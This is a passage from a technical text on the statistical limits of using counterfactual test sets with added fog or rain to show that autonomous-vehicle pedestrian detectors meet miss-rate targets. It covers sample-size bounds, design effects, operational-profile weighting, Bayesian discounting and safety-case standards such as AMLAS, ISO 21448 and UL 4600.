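If the cases are independent and the detector misses each pedestrian with probability *p*, it finds all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most *p*, the tester needs enough cases to bring this probability down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

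*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, this is about 3/*p*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 95% means that a detector exceeding the limit passes at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular detector meets the limit.

If there is one miss, the tester needs considerably more cases to bring the probability of *at most one* miss down to 5% or less. This probability is calculated from the same binomial distribution. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the general formula for small medical trials.

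| Condition | Limit on miss rate | Cases needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.00035 | 8,560 | 13,550 | 17,990 |
| Rain | 0.00005 | 59,900 | 94,900 | 125,900 |
| Clear | 0.00001 | 299,600 | 474,400 | 629,600 |

If the detector misses one of 8,560 foggy cases, the upper limit that the data support for its miss rate rises from 0.00035 to 0.00055, so the test no longer shows that the target is met. The detector may still meet the target, since one in 8,560 is only a third of the permitted rate.

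The tester might then decide to extend the test to 13,550 cases. If that decision comes only after the miss, a detector exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The test plan should therefore set in advance either the number of cases or the rule for extending the test.

After a failure, engineers may repair the detector and either restart the count from zero or keep the failure in it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure and assume that the repair changed nothing. This matters for a counterfactual test set because engineers can retrain the detector on the image it missed. A clean second run on the same images would then provide almost no evidence that the detector meets its target.

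The minimum number of cases also gives a good detector a poor chance of passing. A detector with half the permitted miss rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 8,560 foggy cases without a miss. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore choose sample sizes that give an adequate detector at least an 80% chance of passing. Testing this detector against the fog limit would then take about 55,600 cases, with up to 12 misses allowed.

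If a car encounters 0.5 pedestrians an hour, 2% of them in fog, it needs about 856,000 hours of ordinary driving to encounter 8,560 pedestrians in fog. Adding fog to clear-weather recordings reduces this to about 19,000 hours, provided the generated fog has passed its realism checks. Editing doesn't reduce the driving needed for the clear-weather limit, which still requires 299,600 real encounters, or about 666,000 hours.

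### Two hundred edits of the same street

A tester could also try to avoid the 19,000 hours by taking 40 photographs and making 200 versions of each, with different fog densities, coat colours and parked cars. That gives 8,000 images, close to the number required. If the detector misses nobody, putting *n* = 8,000 into the formula gives an upper limit of 0.037%.

But the 200 versions of one photograph share a street, a camera position and a pedestrian's pose. In the extreme case, the result on one version determines the result on the other 199. The set then contains 40 independent units, or separate pieces of statistical evidence. The upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%, about 200 times the fog limit.

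Most sets lie between these extremes. The usual correction is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have with independent observations. With *m* versions of each scene and a correlation *ρ* between the results on any two versions of the same scene,

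design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*

effective sample size = number of images / design effect

In the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, the 1 is an image's own contribution to the variance. Each of its *m* − 1 siblings adds *ρ*, because a miss on one image makes a miss on the other more likely. With *m* = 200 and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 8,000 images provide about as much information as 383 independent ones.

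| Correlation within a scene | Effective sample size | Approximate upper limit after no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 0.037% |
| 0.01 | 2,676 | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 383 | 0.78% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 40 | 7.2% |

Making more edits of the same scenes hardly helps. A formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of how many human ratings an evaluation needs, implies that a group of observations with correlation *ρ* can never be worth more than 1/*ρ* independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, each scene is worth at most 10 independent images, and the 40 scenes at most 400. To reach an effective size of 8,560, a tester could make 10 edits of each of 1,627 scenes, or about 16,000 images. With 200 edits per scene, the tester would still need 895 scenes, or 179,000 images.

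The effective sample size depends on the correlation between misses. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that the correlation between underlying scores can be a poor substitute. On a set of 11,873 reading-comprehension questions, a model's scores had a correlation of about −0.003 within paragraphs. When Noonan recorded only whether each score was above or below a high cut-off, the correlation was 0.064. A pedestrian detector's misses could therefore cluster even if its confidence is nearly uncorrelated across edits. The effective sample size also depends on the cut-off. In another of Noonan's examples, the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for a cut-off at the median and about 621 for one at the 95th percentile.

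The correlation also depends on what causes the error. Salay and colleagues point out that position errors caused by rain or snow can be independent from frame to frame, unlike those caused by the reflectance of an oncoming car. Test cases with 200 different random raindrop patterns may give fairly independent results, but 200 test cases showing the same unusually dressed pedestrian under different skies may not.

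If the detector misses nobody, the results contain no information about how its misses cluster. The tester has to either take *ρ* from another source, such as an earlier version that did miss people, or count only scenes. Underestimating *ρ* is risky. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

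Even with the right *ρ*, putting the effective size into the zero-failure formula gives only an approximation. Noonan derives the effective size by matching variances, which doesn't guarantee the exact probability of seeing no failures. Suppose that in a few scenes the detector misses about a tenth of the edits, and that it never errs in the others. The correlation can then be 0.1, and 40 scenes without a miss give an upper limit of 0.77% on the overall miss rate, close to the 0.78% in the table. If miss rates instead vary smoothly between scenes, as in a beta-binomial model, the same test result gives a limit of 0.26%. Without evidence for the second pattern, a safety argument should use the larger figure.

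The source photographs may also be related. If all 40 come from one drive on a foggy morning, they share the weather and the camera, so the drive is arguably the independent unit.

### Taking a threshold from clear weather into rain

Patel and Jung measured how much the choice of unit matters. Their LiDAR detector, which discards detections above an uncertainty threshold, combines four networks trained from different random starting points. It reports a car only if at least three of them place a box there. One measure of uncertainty grows as the boxes overlap less, and the other grows as the networks' average confidence falls. Patel and Jung tested whether a threshold chosen in one condition still works in another:

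1. They set a limit on the false acceptance proportion. This is the share of accepted detections in a frame that are wrong, averaged over frames.
2. On recordings from the first condition, they tried thresholds from the strictest upwards. A threshold passed if the data showed, at an error probability of 5%, that it kept the proportion within the limit. They stopped at the first failure and kept the last threshold that had passed.
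3. They applied this threshold unchanged to separate recordings from the second condition and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the proportion there.

With a limit of 10%, for example, the target is "applicable" in the second condition if the whole interval is at or below the limit (such as 4–8%), "not applicable" if the whole interval is above it (12–20%), and "not determined" if the interval straddles it (7–13%). Sometimes even the strictest threshold fails in step 2, so there is no threshold to transfer.

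The recordings were 3,769 frames from 45 drives in KITTI and 6,019 frames from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each in nuScenes. Patel and Jung compared near with far cars in both datasets, and clear weather with rain in the daylight scenes of nuScenes. As a control, they also moved thresholds between the datasets, each of which had a separately trained detector. Before computing any outcome, they set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and exploratory limits of 5% and 10%.

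Counting every frame as an independent unit gave a definite outcome, applicable or not applicable, in 168 of 240 cases. Many of these cases repeat a comparison on a different random division of the same recordings. At the 10% limit, thresholds often failed when moved to far cars or into rain, but passed consistently when moved in the opposite directions. At the 1% limit, the only consistent failure was for a threshold moved from nuScenes to KITTI.

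Consecutive labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show mostly the same cars on the same road. When Patel and Jung counted each recorded sequence once, only five of the 240 outcomes were definite, all of them "applicable" at the 10% limit. In a further run, they kept sequences whole when dividing the data but still counted frames. The consistent failures reappeared, so counting sequences instead of frames had removed them.

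So little was left because of the zero-failure bound. At a limit of 1%, selecting a threshold takes at least 299 independent units without a wrong acceptance. Testing the threshold takes another 368, more than selecting it, because each end of the confidence interval gets only half the error probability. The 150 nuScenes scenes are too few for either step. Only 9 to 12 rain scenes were available for testing, and even a 10% limit requires 36.

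With frames as units, the thresholds that stayed applicable at 1% did so by rejecting at least 71% of the correct detections. Moving the threshold to another condition explains only part of this, since thresholds chosen in the same condition accepted a median of at most 33% of them. A detector that rejects nearly everything meets this target automatically, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones. Patel and Jung therefore report the share of correct detections accepted beside every "applicable" outcome.

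They also found that a common summary score can rise even when a target is no longer met. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. From clear weather to rain, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, which suggests that the uncertainty measure worked at least as well in rain. But with a threshold chosen for the 10% limit, the false acceptance proportion rose from 9% to 17%.

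AUROC measures how well uncertainty separates correct detections from wrong ones, but it does not depend on what share of detections are wrong. That share was 33% in clear weather and 42% in rain. Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of correct detections and 10% of wrong ones in both conditions. Out of 1,000 detections in clear weather, it accepts 402 correct and 33 wrong, so 7.6% of accepted detections are wrong. Out of 1,000 in rain, it accepts 348 correct and 42 wrong, so 10.8% are wrong, even though AUROC can be the same in both conditions. In the real data, wrong detections were also distributed differently across frames, which raised the per-frame average further.

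The rainy scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not have caused the whole change. A counterfactual test set made by adding rain to the clear scenes would remove those differences and supply far more scenes than the 24 rainy daylight ones in the data. But each edited scene would count as only one unit, so nuScenes would still have too few scenes to show that a 1% limit is met.

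### Correcting for too much fog

Because a counterfactual test set can contain far more fog than the road does, its results need the same weighting by share of encounters as the limits in the previous section. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, call the distribution of scenarios in real use the operational profile. Here is an invented example with 1,000 independent cases per condition:

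| Condition | Missed | Miss rate | Share of encounters on the road | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% |
| Rain | 10 | 1.0% | 8% | 0.08% |
| Fog | 65 | 6.5% | 2% | 0.13% |
| All | 77 | 2.57% unweighted | 100% | 0.39% |

The unweighted rate is more than six times too high. Reweighting corrects that, but the overall estimate is still not very precise, and nearly all of its sampling error comes from clear weather. The clear-weather rate has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points and a weight of 90% in the overall estimate. The fog rate has a larger standard error, 0.78 points, but a weight of only 2%. Adding more fog images would therefore improve the estimate for fog but barely reduce the uncertainty of the overall estimate.

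The weights are uncertain too. If fog's true share is 4%, and clear weather's share is lower by the same amount, the total is 0.52%. Zhao and colleagues note that the operational profile is hard to estimate and changes over time, for instance when new roads open. The weights also have to be right within each condition. A set with equal numbers of images at 50 and 150 metres' visibility gives the wrong miss rate for fog if dense fog is much rarer than thin fog.

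Rare conditions are the hardest to weight. If 1,000 independent encounters on the road include none in freezing fog at dusk, such encounters could still make up 0.3% of the total under the zero-failure bound. If the detector missed everyone in them, they would add 0.003 to the miss rate, which is 150 times the overall limit of 0.00002 in the worked example. To show by counting that such encounters are too rare to break the limit, an engineer would need about 150,000 independent encounters with none in freezing fog at dusk. Testing that condition directly or excluding it from the ODD may be more practical.

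In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) include uncertainty about the weights (how often each situation occurs) in the final estimate. They ran an object detector on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. It found 65.3% of the 24,650 labelled people overall, 65.0% of the 4,242 in clear daytime weather, and five of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. They then combined the results for the separate situations, treating both the detection rates and the weights as uncertain. The estimate stayed at 65.3%, but their measure of uncertainty was 21 times as large as when they pooled everyone. By that measure, the combined estimate was only as certain as a pooled estimate from about 1,150 people. Even that number may be too high, because they counted each person as a separate trial, including people in the same image.

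A stricter approach, which needs no weights, is to require the detector to meet the same limit in every condition. Patel and Jung point out that such a detector also meets the limit under any mix of those conditions, provided each condition looks the same in operation as in the test. In the worked example, the detector would have to meet the overall limit of 0.00002 in clear weather, in rain and in fog. Showing this would take about 150,000 independent cases in each condition, with no misses.

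### Giving generated data less weight

A tester with 200 real foggy encounters and 1,000 generated ones can use Bayesian methods to give the generated data partial weight, rather than discarding them or counting them in full. These methods start from a prior, which is the assessor's belief about the failure rate before the test, and update it with the results.

The most direct way to discount the weaker evidence is the power prior, which *ANPP* (2024) describes for clinical trials with data from earlier patients. It raises the probability of the older data to a power between 0 and 1. For 1,000 tests without a failure, (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 0.1 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, so they count as 100 tests. Discounting doesn't remove bias, so if the generated fog is too thin, the discounted results still make the detector look better than it is.

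Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, make the discount depend on a stated belief about how the two sources compare. In their example, a car has driven in a city in winter, and the assessor wants to know whether it is safe there in summer. The claim is that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. They make three assumptions:

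- The assessor is 80% confident that the winter failure rate is at most 0.0001.
- The assessor is equally confident of this for summer.
- The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter.

Many priors fit these assumptions. The method, conservative Bayesian inference, finds the lowest confidence that any of them would give after the test. The table shows the results for one such prior after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure.

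| Possible state of affairs | Belief before | Chance of the clean results | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate 0.0001 in both seasons | 70% | 0.887 | 0.621 |
| 0.0001 in summer, certain failure in winter | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Just over 0.001 in summer, none in winter | 10% | 0.819 | 0.082 |
| Just over 0.001 in both seasons | 10% | 0.301 | 0.030 |

The claim holds in the first two rows, so the confidence in it is 0.621 / 0.733, or 84.7%. Without the winter results, the lowest confidence is 82.7%. The winter results make the last row much less likely, but they don't make the third row less likely, because summer is worse than winter there. The doubt due to the third row therefore remains however much clean winter data the assessor adds.

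Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report higher figures, 84.4% without the winter results and 89.9% with them. These can't be the lowest values under the stated assumptions, because the priors used here satisfy every assumption and give lower ones. The discount is similar, though. They conclude that 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and the calculation here gives about 160.

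Most of the confidence comes from the prior. Before seeing any results, the assessor was 80% confident that the failure rate was well below the claimed limit. Without a prior, showing a failure rate of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 scenarios with no failures.

Zhao and colleagues suggest similar reasoning for simulated tests. Generated fog would take the place of winter, and real fog would take the place of summer. The assessor would need reason to believe that real fog is no harder for the detector than generated fog. A small real sample cannot provide that reason when failures are rare. At a miss rate of 0.00035, 500 real cases contain no miss 84% of the time, so the result would usually be consistent with both a good generator and one whose fog is much too easy.

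Discounting also cannot make up for results that lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. The assessor starts 90% confident that the error rate is at most about one in nine billion, and wants 95% confidence in a looser limit. As long as there are no failures, distinguishing the two kinds of error in the records makes no difference. In one case, the monitor fails once after roughly 900 billion correct decisions. Regaining the lost confidence takes about 10 trillion more correct decisions if the analysis separates the two kinds of error, but only about a thousandth of that if it combines them. The assessor with less information reaches the more optimistic conclusion, so a test log should record misses and false alarms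 separately.

Salako and Muhammad also allow for an assessor's doubt that successive results are independent. The assessor's confidence first rises as successes accumulate and then falls towards zero, because a long run of successes may only mean that conditions stayed easy. Salako and Zhao (2022) report the same effect in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The same doubt applies when a component succeeds on two hundred edits of one easy street, and testing it on more edits of that street cannot resolve the doubt.

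Engineers who retrain the detector must also decide how much weight to give all their earlier results. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that even small changes to a system can alter its behaviour enough to make earlier data unrepresentative, and concludes that Bayesian statistics alone do not justify reducing real-world driving.

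## What can a counterfactual test set support in a safety case, and where does it stop?

Suppose the pedestrian detector finds everyone in 8,560 independent foggy cases, and the generated fog has passed its realism checks. This supports a claim about one component in one condition. A safety case combines this claim with others about exposure, braking and the choice of conditions, and gives the evidence for each. Engineers often diagram the safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, splitting each claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly.

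In the running example, the top claim is that the car causes at most one harmful event from missed pedestrians per million hours within its ODD. With the limits from the earlier worked example, the argument looks like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | Role of counterfactual results |
|---|---|---|
| Missing at most 0.00002 of pedestrians keeps harm within the acceptance criterion | Data on encounters and on harm per miss | None |
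| The list of conditions is complete enough | Hazard analysis, recorded drives | Searches for failures can add conditions |
| In clear weather, the detector misses at most 0.00001 | Real recordings | None |
| In fog, it misses at most 0.00035 | Foggy test cases, real fog recordings | Main evidence, if the realism argument holds |
| The car brakes in time despite brief gaps in detection | Vehicle simulation, track tests | They show which errors to simulate |
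| All of this stays true after release | Monitoring, tests of each new version | The same cases can be run again |

The fog claim depends on claims that the table leaves out. The generated fog must affect the detector as real fog does, the cases must be independent, the labels must be right, and the detector must not have been trained on the test scenes. An assessor who doubts any of these can reject the fog claim even if the detector had a perfect score.

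### A stop-sign detector under AMLAS

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety arguments for machine learning components. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it on data it has not seen, and deploying it. Each stage has a template argument with blanks that engineers fill in for their own component.

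Their example is a camera-based detector for stop signs, with three safety requirements:

- It must detect any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames recorded within 80 metres of the sign.
- The probability of reporting a stop sign where there is none must be below 1% per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 95% comes from how many missed signs would be tolerable per 1,000 miles, how many signs a car passes in that distance, and how many frames it has to detect each one. Paterson and colleagues explain this reasoning but don't give the figures.

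They then translate the requirements into a form that suits machine learning. The detector must reach a mean average precision of 0.90 and maintain it across a table of conditions. The table has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three of ambient light. The sign may also be up to 50% obscured, and its damage may range from none to severe. Read strictly, the requirement covers 1,728 combinations, far more than anyone could photograph. Counterfactual results enter the argument here, because a tester can add the fog or the damage to a photograph of a sign.

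Before a tester could use the example, "medium" fog would have to be defined as a visibility in metres. The metric would also need tightening, because mean average precision combines misses, false alarms and position errors at all distances. A detector could score 0.90 and still miss too many signs between 60 and 80 metres away. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers must show the score guarantees the three original requirements. With a counterfactual test set, a tester can also measure the first requirement directly, by calculating how often the detector finds the sign in frames taken within 80 metres of it, for each condition.

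### What the standards require

ISO 21448:2022 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to test the known hazardous scenarios and show that the unknown ones pose little enough risk. A counterfactual test set mainly helps with known scenarios, since someone has to think of a condition before adding it to an image. As Burton (2022) explains in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, the standard also requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal and measurable validation targets that developers use to argue that the criterion is met.

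ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It requires an assurance argument and describes a four-phase development process, with one phase for specifying and collecting training and test data. But it does not specify the safety requirements an AI system must meet (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025, *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*).

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, is organised around the safety case. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes UL 4600 and ISO 21448 as conceptual frameworks for making safety assessments more valid.

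None of these documents specifies how many test images are needed, or what realism score generated images must exceed to count as evidence. The developer has to convince an assessor on both points.

### The driverless train

Railway engineers have even less guidance. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, mentions AI but does not explain how to use or certify it, according to *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025). A German research project on a driverless regional train, safe.trAIn, therefore had to develop its own safety argument for a component that detects obstacles on the track.

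Thomas and Conrad list the five parts of the project's strategy: development processes suited to perception, unconventional redundancy, an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation. They doubt that a single machine-learning component can reach more than a low level of safety integrity. The rest of the required integrity has to come from the design of the whole system, for example by pairing the network with a conventional algorithm or checking its output against a map.

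Zeller and Schnitzer, of Siemens, report that an earlier AMLAS safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system had become huge despite its very restricted ODD, and that it was still unclear whether the argument was complete. The safe.trAIn project instead started from a list of 22 known problems with AI, such as inaccurate labels or lack of robustness. Engineers break each problem down into goals for the particular train, set a requirement they can check, and assign a method for producing the evidence. Experts often have to choose the thresholds by judgement, because nobody can calculate how much a given problem affects the safety of the whole train.

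This scheme already includes counterfactual methods. For problems with the data, Zeller and Schnitzer cite Gannamaneni and colleagues' work on matching similar pedestrians and Cheng and colleagues' coverage measure. But the project could not show that it had dealt with the gap between synthetic and real data. Zeller and Schnitzer know of methods for measuring the gap, but of no publication that adequately demonstrates its absence. The project also could not show that the detector was reliable in unusual cases, partly because engineers would first need a way to identify them.

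The size of the test was probably a smaller obstacle. safe.trAIn accepts a 1% probability of failure on demand, meaning the system may fail in one of every 100 situations where it is needed. By the zero-failure bound, 299 independent cases without a miss would support that rate with 95% confidence, and a simulator can produce 299 scenes quickly. It is harder to persuade an assessor that those scenes are as difficult as real ones.

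The 1% target is also more lenient than the one Gleirscher and colleagues used for a freight train. They assumed that a train needs its obstacle detection twice a day. With that assumption, a 1% failure rate would give 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ failures an hour, more than 8,000 times their limit. Real obstacles may be much rarer, which would narrow the gap between the two targets.

### What this kind of evidence does well

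A pedestrian detector has to handle a child stepping out from behind a parked van in dense fog, but testers cannot safely stage this with a real child and a moving car. Waiting for it to happen on the road would expose people to an untested system. Adding fog to recordings made in clear weather also saves most of the driving needed to record real encounters in fog.

Paired images also make failures easier to interpret than most tests of whole vehicles do. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 simulated accidents produced by AV-Fuzzer, a tool that searches for dangerous traffic scenarios. Other vehicles were to blame for 151 of them. If a detector finds the woman in a regenerated clear image, which serves as the control, but misses her in fog, no other driver can be responsible. Damage from editing is also an unlikely explanation, because the control was regenerated too.

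Engineers can run the same image pairs on every new version of the detector. If version 12 misses 30 people whom version 11 found, the engineers know which 30 and can inspect the images. This comparison is harder in a simulated drive, where a small change in braking alters every later camera image.

Finding a fault also takes much less evidence than ruling faults out. A single miss that engineers later reproduce in real fog establishes that the weakness exists, even if the test set has the wrong mix of weather and far too few independent scenes to estimate a miss rate.

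### Conditions nobody listed

A counterfactual test set contains only the conditions its makers included. The RailSem19 test images, for example, covered nearly every pair of labels but contained no fog. A detector could pass every case in such a set and still fail on a condition the set leaves out, such as a pedestrian carrying a mirror.

Field data can reveal such gaps. In shadow mode, the software runs during normal operation without controlling the vehicle, and engineers compare its output with what happened. Shadow mode is slow to reveal gaps that involve rare conditions. If a condition occurs in one of every 100,000 encounters, a fleet needs about 300,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. At 0.5 encounters an hour, that takes 600,000 hours, or 300 days for 1,000 cars that each drive two hours a day. A person or an automatic check also has to notice the miss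 in the recordings.

Runtime monitoring offers protection in the meantime. A monitor estimates whether the current input resembles the detector's training data, and the vehicle slows down or stops if it does not. The monitor can fail too, and Zeller and Schnitzer say the train still needs a reliable one. Testers can partly check a monitor with a counterfactual test set by gradually thickening the fog in a scene and recording whether the monitor raises an alarm before the detector starts to miss people. This test does not show how the monitor would respond to the mirror.

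### Reused tests and shared blind spots

Suppose a team builds 20 versions of the detector, each of which misses 5% of pedestrians in fog, and tests them all on the same 1,000 cases. If their scores vary independently, chance alone will make the best-scoring version appear to miss only about 3.7%. On new cases it would still miss about 5%. Scores on the same images are not fully independent, which makes the effect smaller. But engineers also study the images that the detector missed and train the next version on similar ones, which can improve the score on this set much more than it improves the detector.

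AMLAS encourages this cycle up to a point. When verification reveals a condition in which the detector fails, engineers may revise the requirements and collect more data for that condition. The method therefore lists development data, internal test data and verification data separately. Developers could use one part of a counterfactual test set freely while a separate team held back the other. The held-back part should come from different drives, because a new edit of a familiar street adds little as a test. It also loses value each time the developers learn a result from it, so the separate team has to keep adding scenes.

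It helps to test on scenes that were not used in training, with conditions generated by a method that was not used in training either. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, trained a segmentation network further on images with artificial noise, blur, fog and other alterations, then tested it on a different simulated route with weather rendered by the simulator. Its average IoU rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain, so the network had learned more than the appearance of one fog filter. Its score in clear weather also rose, from 0.663 to 0.718, so some of the gain may have come from the additional street scenes.

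The generator and the detector may also have been trained on the same photographs. If few of those photographs show wheelchair users in fog, the detector may be poor at finding them and the generator poor at drawing them. When adding fog to a street scene with a wheelchair user, the generator might turn the wheelchair into an object more common in the photographs, just as the generator by Buburuzan and colleagues turned a horse into a brown car. The detector would then pass the test because the generator had removed the difficult object.

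Using a second, unrelated generator reduces this risk. A fog equation is not trained on foggy photographs, so agreement between an equation and a diffusion model is better evidence than agreement between two diffusion models, whose developers may have collected many of the same images from the web. The two methods are still not fully independent, because the Clear2Fog pipeline uses a trained network to estimate distances, and that network could also misjudge the wheelchair. Real recordings of unusual road users, held back from both developers, are the best check on the most worrying cases.

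### When the detector fails and the car does not

A set of single images cannot show whether the detector misses each person briefly or a few people for several seconds. Testers can edit whole sequences instead, and some generators alter camera images and LiDAR scans together. Even then, the car's behavior depends on the software that tracks objects and applies the brakes.

Burton distinguishes an error by the trained model from a failure of the larger system, which happens only if the steps that check and correct the model's output miss the error.

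A car can also fail when its detector works. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots in simulation and found that seven braked inconsistently. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it started braking at that speed than when it was already braking from 30. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres. Li and colleagues treat this as a fault in how the software controls the car, so better detection would not fix it.

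A vehicle test can also hide a perception failure. Li and colleagues describe a car merging onto a main road as another approaches at the same speed. The two can collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. If one starts more than 10 metres further from that point than the other, they will not collide even if the merging car's software completely ignores the other vehicle, so the car can pass the test by luck.

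Lambertenghi and colleagues compared 32 kinds of image alteration at the component and vehicle levels. They applied each at five strengths, the strongest of which left the scene barely understandable to a person. At the component level, they scored the segmentation network by IoU on simulated streets. At the vehicle level, they had DAVE-2, a network that turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands, drive ten roads at each strength in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. The table shows averages over the five strengths for some of the alterations.

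| Alteration | Segmentation: IoU | Udacity: roads completed | Donkey Car: roads completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Across the 31 alterations with results at both levels, the correlation between segmentation IoU and roads completed is 0.09 in Udacity and −0.15 in Donkey Car. A tester who ranked alterations by their effect on segmentation would therefore have learned almost nothing about which ones endanger this car. Impulse noise, for example, badly damages the segmentation but hardly affects the driving. The car leaves the road in most of the Udacity runs with snow, which barely affects the segmentation.

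The comparison is indirect because the segmentation network was not part of the car. It had a different task from the driving network and learned from different images, so the results do not show a single component failing harmlessly. Completion rates in the two simulators are also only weakly correlated (0.30), although both used DAVE-2, trained separately for each. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that differences in how the simulated cars move explain part of this. A better experiment would run one detector on the altered images and then put the same detector in the car.

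### Simulating what the car receives

Fei, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving*, link the two levels differently. The group, from Volvo Cars, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the software company Zenseact, starts from a common kind of simulation in which the car receives a perfect list of every object within its field of view. This is fast, because the computer doesn't have to render any images, but it makes the car look safer than it is. They add errors to the list in four steps:

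1. The simulator supplies the conditions, such as fog, rain, darkness and the distance to the car ahead.
2. A Bayesian network estimates how much contrast and sharpness reach the camera. Fog scatters light, spray puts drops on the lens, and darkness adds noise.
3. From this, it calculates the probability of errors. For example, detection is likely to fail if the contrast is less than three times the noise, and likely to succeed if it is more than six times the noise. Two vehicles that overlap in the image may merge into one detection.
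4. At each time step, the software randomly removes or alters objects accordingly, and the driving software reacts to the altered list.

In the first test, the car approached a stationary vehicle in darkness. The vehicle repeatedly vanished for short periods from the list of detected objects, but the car slowed down almost exactly as it did with perfect information. In the second, the car followed a moving vehicle through fog and rain. Its speed again hardly changed, but its acceleration became jerky. In the third, a vehicle ahead pulled out of the lane and revealed another one. The perception system merged the two into a single wide object that seemed closer than either was, and the car braked when it should not have. Counting only missed objects would not have caught this error, the only one that noticeably changed the car's speed.

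The good results for missed detections call for some caution. The software draws new errors at each time step, so long gaps in detection are probably rarer than they would be in real fog. Fei and colleagues also based the error probabilities on physics and engineering assumptions, and have not yet calibrated them against real sensor data.

Counterfactual tests could supply some of the missing figures. A tester could measure how often the actual detector misses a vehicle at 150, 100 and 50 metres' visibility, and enter those rates in the Bayesian network. Edited sequences could show how long the gaps in detection last. The simulation would then show which of the detector's weaknesses lead to late or unnecessary braking, so engineers would know which to fix first.

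### A failure rate, or only a list of faults?

Researchers disagree about whether tests like these can support a number. Burton thinks they can contribute to one. In his account, a safety requirement has an assumption and a guarantee. For the running example, the assumption might be that a pedestrian is within 40 metres and visibility is at least 40 metres, and the guarantee that the detector finds the pedestrian. The measured failure rate is then

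*λ* = inputs that meet the assumption but violate the guarantee / inputs that meet the assumption

and 1 − *λ* must reach the level that the acceptance criterion demands. Because nobody knows exactly how often each kind of input occurs on the road, Burton regards a measured rate as usually insufficient by itself. He would combine it with targeted tests of the model's weaknesses, which is where counterfactual results fit best, and with evidence that other parts of the system catch the remaining errors.

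In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still find gaps between what assurance arguments for AI-based autonomy achieve and the integrity expected of conventional safety-critical systems. They expect a combination of methods to narrow these gaps somewhat.

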